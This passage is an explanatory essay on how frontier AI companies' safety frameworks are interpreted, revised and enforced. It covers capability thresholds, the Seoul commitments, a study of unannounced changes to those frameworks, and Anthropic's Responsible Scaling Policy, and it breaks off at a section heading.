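# How Safety Standards for Frontier AI Are Refined, Interpreted and Enforced After Adoption, and Who Decides

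## What happens to a safety standard after it is adopted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, standards bodies and the companies that build these models have adopted many safety standards, which set out what a developer must do to keep the risks acceptable. The term covers laws, voluntary codes, technical standards and companies' own policies. Drafters tend to use general words such as "severe risk" or "appropriate measures", partly because nobody can foresee what next year's models will be able to do. After adoption, someone has to decide what those words require of a particular model, and quite often that person works for the company that built it.

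In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a typical example, Amazon promises not to deploy frontier models that exceed certain risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". The thresholds mark abilities that could create "severe risks". A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives a non-expert enough "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools offer, to make and use such a weapon reliably.

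It is hard to check whether Amazon has kept this promise, because its main terms are vague. Suppose that five novices in a hundred complete a dangerous laboratory step with a search engine, and nine in a hundred complete it with the model. The framework gives no figure for deciding whether that difference is "material". The comparison with public tools is also unsettled, because rival companies' models are public tools too, and each new release could make Amazon's model look less dangerous. Other developers have fixed their baselines, in different ways. In the wordings collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Amazon will judge whether safeguards are "appropriate" by testing whether they "adequately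 mitigate" the risk, but "adequately" is just as general. Amazon also rules out public deployment in one passage and deployment of any kind in another, so it is unclear whether the promise covers a model that only a few chosen customers can use.

Amazon's senior leadership answers these questions. The team that runs the tests reports any crossed threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and review the test results before deciding whether to launch. The framework's governance section gives nobody outside the company a part in that decision.

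### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Amazon's document is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The central element of most frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies set such thresholds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting promises "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices to build a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier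 Model Forum, an industry association, separates thresholds for dangerous abilities from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment, which apply later. The rest of a framework usually covers how often and how rigorously to test, how to prevent theft of the model, when to halt work, who is accountable, and how the company may revise the policy. All twelve companies provided for revision.

Companies' thresholds differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' wording on cyberattacks and found that the same model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's measures what the model can do and Google DeepMind's measures how much expected harm it adds. Companies also rely on private tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Bengio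 and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why general words leave some cases undecided. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are plainly vehicles. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with these plain cases but lack others. Hart calls this open texture, meaning that a word's application is clear in central cases and undecided in others. Further definitions reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, since they too consist of general words that someone must interpret.

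Hart also thought it a mistake to want a rule so detailed that it settled every case beforehand. Lawmakers do not know what combinations of facts will arise, so they have not decided what they want in cases they never pictured. The people who banned vehicles from the park, for example, preferred quiet to traffic, but they never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. Whoever decides whether the ban covers toy cars makes that choice for the first time, and so makes the rule's aim more definite. Declaring that everything with a motor is a vehicle would, Hart wrote, settle "in advance, but also in the dark" cases the drafter had not pictured.

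AI companies have been in the same position. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework listed some abilities that might need stronger safeguards, though the company could not yet name a threshold for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic explained that by the time models had these abilities, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic did not yet know what the evidence would show, and it had not decided how much useful defence it would give up to hinder attackers.

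Lon Fuller criticized Hart's account in their 1958 debate in the *Harvard Law Review*. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck there as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but few people would think the rule was aimed at it. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller concluded that the words of a rule never determine a legal result on their own. Under Hart's account, a developer applying a safety standard has discretion only in doubtful cases. Fuller's view makes purpose relevant in every case, so a developer whose model squarely meets a threshold could still argue that the threshold was never meant for a model like that.

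### Elaboration, interpretation, amendment and enforcement

Four kinds of act give an adopted standard its effect: elaboration, interpretation, amendment and enforcement. Elaboration adds detail to a standard without replacing it. Amazon would be elaborating its promise if it published a list of laboratory tasks and a pass mark for "material uplift". Interpretation means deciding what the existing words require in a particular case. Amazon's leaders would be interpreting the promise if they decided that the four extra novices in a hundred were not material. Amendment changes the words, for example by replacing "non-expert" with "expert". Enforcement means establishing that someone has broken the standard and attaching a consequence, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

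Amending a standard and interpreting it usually involve separate procedures. An amendment may need a vote, a public notice or a new law, while an interpretation may need only an internal memo. Those in charge of a standard therefore have a reason to label a change as whatever requires the lighter procedure. For example, if everyone had understood "severe" harm to include an attack that killed a hundred people, guidance that sets the threshold at a thousand deaths amends the standard, even though it looks like elaboration. An agency can also interpret a standard by enforcing it, since every other company learns from the first fine how the agency reads the text.

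Small edits also deserve suspicion, because changing a few words can alter what a commitment requires. Such a revision is a material change, as distinct from a change of wording only. In its older framework, as METR quotes it, Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that is one of several possible aids to an attacker could fall below the old threshold but meet the new one, so the trigger has become stricter. But Meta also changed its commitment for when a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. It used to promise to "stop development" and take the measures in an accompanying table, and the newer sentence mentions only the table.

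Sometimes a company promises to fill a gap in its safety standard but later amends the standard instead. Anthropic had said that it would work out missing capability thresholds, including one for cyberattacks, "in a future iteration of this policy". Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the cyber category before the company had ever set its threshold. Anthropic continued to test for the ability, but the policy did not commit it to applying safeguards if a model reached a given result.

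### Precise rules and general standards

General wording leaves much power to whoever applies it, but the choice between general and precise wording also affects cost. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed these costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), where he distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act ("no more than 90 kilometres an hour"). Much of the content of a standard, in Kaplow's narrower sense of the word, is decided afterwards, when a judge or an official determines whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. A rule costs more to write because somebody must gather the information first. A general standard costs more to apply because each company has to pay for advice on what it means and each official has to work it out again.

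Let *D* be the extra cost of drafting the rule, *s* the saving each time somebody applies the rule instead of the general standard, and *n* the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when *n* × *s* is greater than *D*, or in other words when

*n* > *D* / *s*.

In an example with invented numbers, a regulator can spend $0.5 million drafting a requirement for "appropriate safeguards", or $2.5 million on experts, trials and hearings to produce a list of the exact safeguards. Applying the general phrase to one model costs the developer and regulator $150,000 between them, while applying the list costs $50,000. The list therefore saves $100,000 per model and recovers its extra $2 million cost after 20 models, which takes two years at ten new models a year. If the list remains useful for four years, it saves $4 million, a net gain of $2 million. If new techniques make it obsolete after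 one year, it has saved $1 million, half its extra cost, and the regulator must start paying for the next list.

So how long a rule lasts matters as much as how good it is. With *r* applications a year, a rule has to last longer than *D* / (*r* × *s*) years. Rules for frontier AI are applied rarely, because few companies build such models, and they date quickly, because the technology changes fast. The best-known precise rules in the field count computation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples: the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk once a general-purpose model's training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports from 10²⁶. Such thresholds are easy to apply, but developers now also make models more capable by letting them use more computing power while composing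 an answer, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and the training count doesn't include that computation. Thresholds based on scores on a benchmark, a standard test for models, also become less useful over time, because the test hardly separates models once most of them score near the top.

The arithmetic omits the harm an outdated rule does, beyond the wasted drafting work, when it catches safe models and misses dangerous ones. It also omits two advantages of rules. People can learn what a rule requires more easily than what a general standard requires, so they are more likely to act on it. A general standard also lets a developer that alone knows what a safeguard would cost exaggerate the burden in a dispute over what the standard requires. Rapid change therefore weakens the case for precise rules, but it doesn't show that developers should interpret general standards themselves.

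Hart described an arrangement that avoids part of the dilemma, in which a legislature requires "safe systems of work" and a specialised body specifies what counts as safe in each industry, if necessary after hearing evidence and argument. The legislature may delay penalties until that body has done so, so that companies are not punished under a rule they could not have known. The EU uses a similar method for its AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice that spells out the statutory duties. Courts can also make a standard more specific, though more slowly, by applying a phrase such as "reasonable care" case by case. Their precedents gradually turn the phrase into something closer to a rule, but the first defendants learn what it required only after they have acted.

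### Consensus and other ways of deciding

In technical standardisation, the bodies that fill in a standard decide by consensus. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013), part of the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), reproduces the formal definition from Guide 2 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC. Consensus is general agreement in which no "important part of the concerned interests" keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, reached through a process that includes an attempt to hear all parties and reconcile their arguments. According to an accompanying note, consensus "need not imply unanimity".

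If sixteen members of a twenty-member committee favour a draft and four oppose it, the draft fails under unanimity and passes under simple majority. It would also pass the vote that ISO and IEC hold on a draft sent out for enquiry, which, in the 2009 text quoted in *DIS rules*, needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Whether there is consensus depends on who the four are and what they object to. The committee has consensus if they merely dislike the layout or give way after discussion, but not if they are the only members who represent workers and they keep insisting that the draft ignores a serious hazard, whatever the result of the vote. ISO/IEC's procedural directives therefore require committees to resolve substantial objections as well as count votes. Where one authority decides, as Amazon's leadership does, it may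 hear objections, but nobody has to resolve them.

The Guide 2 definition leaves room for judgment, because someone must decide which interests are "important" and when opposition is "sustained". The PEFC Council (2006), which endorses forest certification schemes, adopted the wording unchanged and still had to issue a guideline on how to interpret it. Its board applied the guideline only to schemes that sought endorsement after its approval. A clarification of the existing meaning would have applied to earlier applicants too, so the guideline worked partly like a new rule.

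### Four questions to ask of any standard

The first question about an adopted standard is who supplies the detail. It may be the developer, an agency, a committee of experts or a court, and the body named in the text may not be the one that does the work. The second is how the decision is made, whether by consensus, unanimity, some form of majority, or one official or executive alone. The third is who can contest the result, which depends on who may see the decision and the reasons for it, and on whether anyone has the power to overturn it. The fourth is what follows a breach, which may be a fine, the loss of a licence, bad publicity or nothing.

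Amazon supplies the detail of its own promise, and its senior leadership makes the decisions. The framework gives outsiders no way to appeal and contains no penalty, but the law can add penalties without any change to the framework. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company's interpretation of its own framework becomes a legal question.

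## The Seoul commitments: companies set and revise their own thresholds

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later, by METR's count. Amazon published its framework in February 2025, just before the deadline in the commitments.

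### What the companies promised

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which those risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company planned to keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. The company would also check whether its models had breached a threshold or were close to one. If no safeguard could bring a model's risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

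The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" does not identify who decides what is intolerable, and neither does the rest of the text. Companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but "trusted actors" is undefined, and a government that gives input has no power to approve or refuse. The companies clearly apply the thresholds themselves, since they may go on developing and deploying a model only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Each company must also explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in judging its risks, its framework and its compliance, but it could meet this requirement by explaining that they take no part.

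The text also lets companies revise their own thresholds. Their approaches "may evolve" because the science is young, and they will give their reasons for any changes "through public updates". They need nobody's consent, and a revised threshold does not have to meet any minimum level of strictness.

The UK government announced at the end of the same summit that 27 countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. These might have provided an external standard, but in the meantime each company wrote its own thresholds.

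### Four versions of an intolerable risk

The table compares how four companies defined a level of help with weapons at which they would require stronger safeguards. METR collected the wording in December 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since revised their frameworks.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
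| OpenAI ("High") | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Reference scenarios for attacks with such weapons |
| Microsoft ("High") | A medium-skilled person, for example with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" | Developing and delivering a known threat |

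A biology graduate is a "novice" in OpenAI's framework and "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's. Suppose a model can teach this graduate to grow a known pathogen but cannot help spread it. The model meets OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating the threat. It probably does not meet Anthropic's or Microsoft's, which also cover deployment or delivery. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm to expect, which depends on how many people would try. Each wording is defensible, but, as with the cyberattack thresholds, the same model can meet some companies' thresholds without meeting others'.

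xAI tried a number instead. As Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) records, the company's criterion for deployment at the end of 2025 was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. Anyone with the test results could check that, but a model that was dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. In June 2026 xAI replaced the figure with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria that include "a margin of security".

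The companies had also promised to explain how they arrived at their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no such explanation in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Every signatory had accepted that it might have to stop developing a model, but METR found conditions for doing so in only eight of the twelve published frameworks, with none in those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

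### Late and missing frameworks

The deadline was 10 February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul announcement, and Naver followed in June 2024. Most of the rest waited until the last week. According to the dates in Zhu's collection, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published between 3 and 9 February, xAI released a draft on the day of the deadline, and Cohere published a day late. xAI did not issue a final version until 20 August.

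So ten of the original sixteen companies had at least a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, covers the other six. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In September 2026 Zhu still counted only twelve developers with frameworks, the ten plus Magic and NVIDIA, which had joined later.

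The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on some part of the promise. Its spokesman Jimmy Pham called on governments and civil society to stop companies benefiting from the reputation that safety promises bring without keeping those promises. The Seoul text contains no penalty, so the main risk for a company that missed the deadline was bad publicity.

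### Companies as judges of their own compliance

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argued that this arrangement has no overseer. Rost applied six questions from political theory to six ways of governing AI, including the regulation of medical devices and of software used in criminal sentencing. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers did worst, failing on four of the six questions. Rost assessed accountability using three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can see what an organisation does, the organisation must justify itself to a competent forum, and the forum can impose consequences. AI companies define safety, test their own models against that definition, interpret the results and choose what to disclose. Rost found no forum that could question or penalise them.

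Rost called this "self-referential opacity" and contrasted it with ordinary commercial secrecy. If a company hides the formula of its sentencing software, a court can order disclosure, and any competent statistician can then assess the formula. A frontier developer could publish every test result and still be the only party with authority to decide whether the results cross its threshold. An article in Tech Policy Press concluded that government, academia and civil society should set and oversee the thresholds.

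Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost concedes that voluntary schemes may fail because companies designed them to be weak, regardless of how capable the models are. The claim that nobody can impose consequences is also too strong. California's Senate Bill 53, which Rost treats as a reporting law, also requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks.

A company that assesses its own models can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first time the company had put any model at that level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. In August, when OpenAI already suspected that Astra had met the threshold, it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning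 run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The same company therefore judged that its model had met the threshold, chose the response and began revising the framework that sets the threshold.

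### Measuring silent revision

People outside a company have no say in such a revision, but they can read it, and most companies publish an account of the changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader would learn from those accounts alone. The study covers every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

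Zhu defined a commitment as any statement that ties the company to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A change counted as material if it altered any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's own account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

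Meta's 2026 changelog, for example, records that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Zhu coded that change as announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". Readers can tell from this where to look but not whether the discussions became more or less frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced. OpenAI once promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside testing, a silent change that none of the changelog's twelve items mentioned.

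The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. For one revision, let *M* be the number of material changes, *P* the number that the company partially announced and *S* the number on which it was silent. Then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*.

Partial announcements count as announcements in the lenient rate but not in the strict rate. The difference between the two rates, *P* / *M*, is the share of changes that the company announced only partially.

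In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0, which loosened several unilateral commitments. Zhu found 86 material changes. In its account of the revision, which ran to about 14,000 words, Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and omitted 27. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 67% if partial announcements are counted as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they are not (the lenient rate). The omitted changes included dropping the promise to maintain a list of capabilities that still lacked thresholds and moving promises about security audits into a separate compliance document.

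### What the comparison found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the company.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
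| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Overall, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one. When Zhu counted by section instead of by individual commitment, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. The strict rate was higher for accounts written as prose (70%) than for itemised changelogs (61%), but with only eight revisions that difference could easily be chance. Longer accounts were hardly more informative than short ones.

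xAI made the remaining four revisions, which contained 88 material changes in total. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement for any of the four. In Seoul, xAI had promised to explain changes of approach through public updates, so this looks like a clear breach, but the commitments made nobody responsible for declaring one.

Zhu also found that, across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. On the strict reading, companies said nothing about roughly 70% of these changes and roughly 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

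One of the weakened commitments was a Google DeepMind threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it had brought about, or could bring about, AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new version dropped the baseline years as well as the "2x", though the latter was only an example. It also dropped the words "can or", so the threshold now covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate research, not one that could be. Under the old text, an outsider who measured a doubling in the pace of research could have argued that a model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind can now answer that a doubling is not substantial, or that it is using a different historical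 baseline.

Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the passage that defines which models its framework covers. The framework therefore no longer covered models that equal the frontier without exceeding it.

### How much weight the figures can bear

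Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, assisted with the first pass and repeated it three times, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but poorly on whether a company had announced, partially announced or omitted them. On that question they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. A further weakness is that Anthropic made all the machine coders and its own framework was in the sample.

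Most of these disagreements were about the line between "announced" and "partially announced", which affects the strict rate. The line between "partially announced" and "silent" also moved. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is safer to quote.

The evidence that companies often leave changes unmentioned is stronger than the evidence that they mention weakenings less often than strengthenings. The second finding appears only on the strict reading. On the lenient one, companies were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that chance could easily explain. The pattern does hold in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those contain very few strengthenings to compare (OpenAI's has two). The significance test for the pooled figures also treats every change as independent,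 although changes come in batches written by the same people.

Zhu also stresses that the data do not show anyone's motive. Companies failed to properly announce 62% of the commitments they added, which would be surprising if they were trying to hide bad news. Zhu takes one possible explanation from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster: the people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and lose sight of the individual commitments that changed under each theme. This would explain why changes go unannounced in general, but not why weakenings would go unannounced more often than other changes. To explain that difference, if it is real, Zhu turns to research on organisations that advertise their formal rules while doing something else in practice. Without a comparison with other industries, nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high, and banks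 or airlines might do no better with their own safety manuals.

### Learning and erosion

The best argument for revision is that the first frameworks were guesses. The Seoul signatories said their approaches would change with the science, which has not settled much since. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts did not agree on what a company should do once a model breaches a threshold. They were also divided on thresholds based on training computation, which some thought companies could game.

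Under such conditions, dropping a precise trigger can be sensible. Naver's first framework required an early assessment whenever a model's performance had risen sixfold, and in 2026 the company replaced this trigger with criteria on context, use and impact. Under Zhu's rules, this change counts as a weakening. But a sixfold rise in general performance may have been a poor indicator of danger, in which case Naver lost little by dropping it.

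Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a Future of Life Institute index in which seven outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long pressed for drastic action on AI and several reviewers share its fears, so their verdict is not neutral. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights for others to adapt and inspect. It added that having a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone was itself a risk.

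The texts partly support the reviewers on the pause promises, though. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In 2024 the company replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

Some frameworks also let companies take their competitors into account. OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds given what competitors already offer. Both provisions have some justification, since one company's restraint achieves less when a rival has already released the same ability. But the Seoul text makes no exception for rivals' behaviour, and if a threshold moves with the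 least careful competitor, it no longer marks a level of risk that anyone has judged intolerable.

Readings of OpenAI's April 2025 revision differed widely. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing a "high" risk one with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Zhu counted 30 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, two strengthened and ten added. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new version for clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and for taking misaligned models inside the company more seriously. But it also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment",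 because it generally left open how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. This mixed assessment seems the fairest, since the revision improved OpenAI's safety plan but made its commitments easier to meet.

Zhu's data show whether each change weakened or strengthened a commitment and whether the company pointed it out, but judging whether a threshold was too strict in the first place requires evidence about the models. The count also gives every change the same weight, so doubling the interval between reviews matters as much as abandoning a pause. The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If those count as material changes too, weakenings make up 230 of 479, or 48%. New commitments do not necessarily make up for lost ones, though, particularly where a company has added a procedure and dropped a promise to stop. To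 tell whether companies were learning from evidence or eroding their standards, a researcher would need to know what evidence each company had when it loosened a threshold, and how close its next model was to crossing it.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California already makes large developers justify material changes, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog stating how and why a framework has changed. But a company can give reasons for a revision without identifying every change in it. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions made before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five made after. That is too few revisions to show that the law had no effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

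A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion, is the simplest way to make a revision visible. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its framework, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu traced the small revision that followed, version 3.1, and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries that Anthropic published with it did not properly identify two of them.

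Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty by itself, but the study's own evidence suggests otherwise. A redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones, and for two of the five changes in version 3.1, neither the redline nor the summaries stated whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A list would leave out any change the developer considered trivial, because the developer would draw it up and decide what counts as "material". It would make sense to require both, because readers could then search the redline for anything missing from the list.

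Readers would also need the old versions. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, but when Zhu looked for the first three, the company had withdrawn them from the site that hosts the document, so readers could not check the changes it reported.

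## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: the developer as interpreter

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has issued eight more versions since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed it as current. The company has interpreted the policy strictly at some times and loosened it at others. Since early 2026, an outside evaluator has published opinions on the results.

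### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves most decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy and whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have smaller roles. The Trust is a separate body that elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock.

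| Decision | Who makes it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy's words mean in a particular case | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named |
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate, and whether to go ahead with a model | The chief executive and the officer | The board and the Trust, which receive the decision afterwards |
| Whether to go ahead when the case relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks | The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust | Nobody named |
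| Changes to the policy | The board | The chief executive and the officer propose them, and the board consults the Trust |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The board, which Anthropic consults |

The policy also lets any employee report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least 200 employees see each risk report in full. If an employee's report concerns the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. If an employee's report proves justified, Anthropic itself chooses the "appropriate and proportional corrective action". About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover "substantive outcomes". The firm could therefore confirm that the right two people had approved a risk assessment without checking whether the assessment was correct.

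### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those it had used for any earlier model. They include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security against theft of the model.

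The threshold for these safeguards was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons.) The policy gave no figure for "significantly". In one of Anthropic's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. A sceptic could answer that the trial did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

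Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Since version 2.0, in October 2024, the policy had required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". If Anthropic's staff could not make that case, the company had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

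The burden of proof mattered more here than the wording of the threshold. If the policy had required safeguards only after a finding of "significant" help, the company could have argued about the word for months while selling the model. Because doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards, the vagueness of "significantly" made an early release without them harder to justify. But Anthropic still decided what counted as "sufficiently far", and it no longer had to use tests fixed beforehand. It had dropped that requirement in version 2.0, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or exaggerate old ones, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

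### An edit eight days before the release

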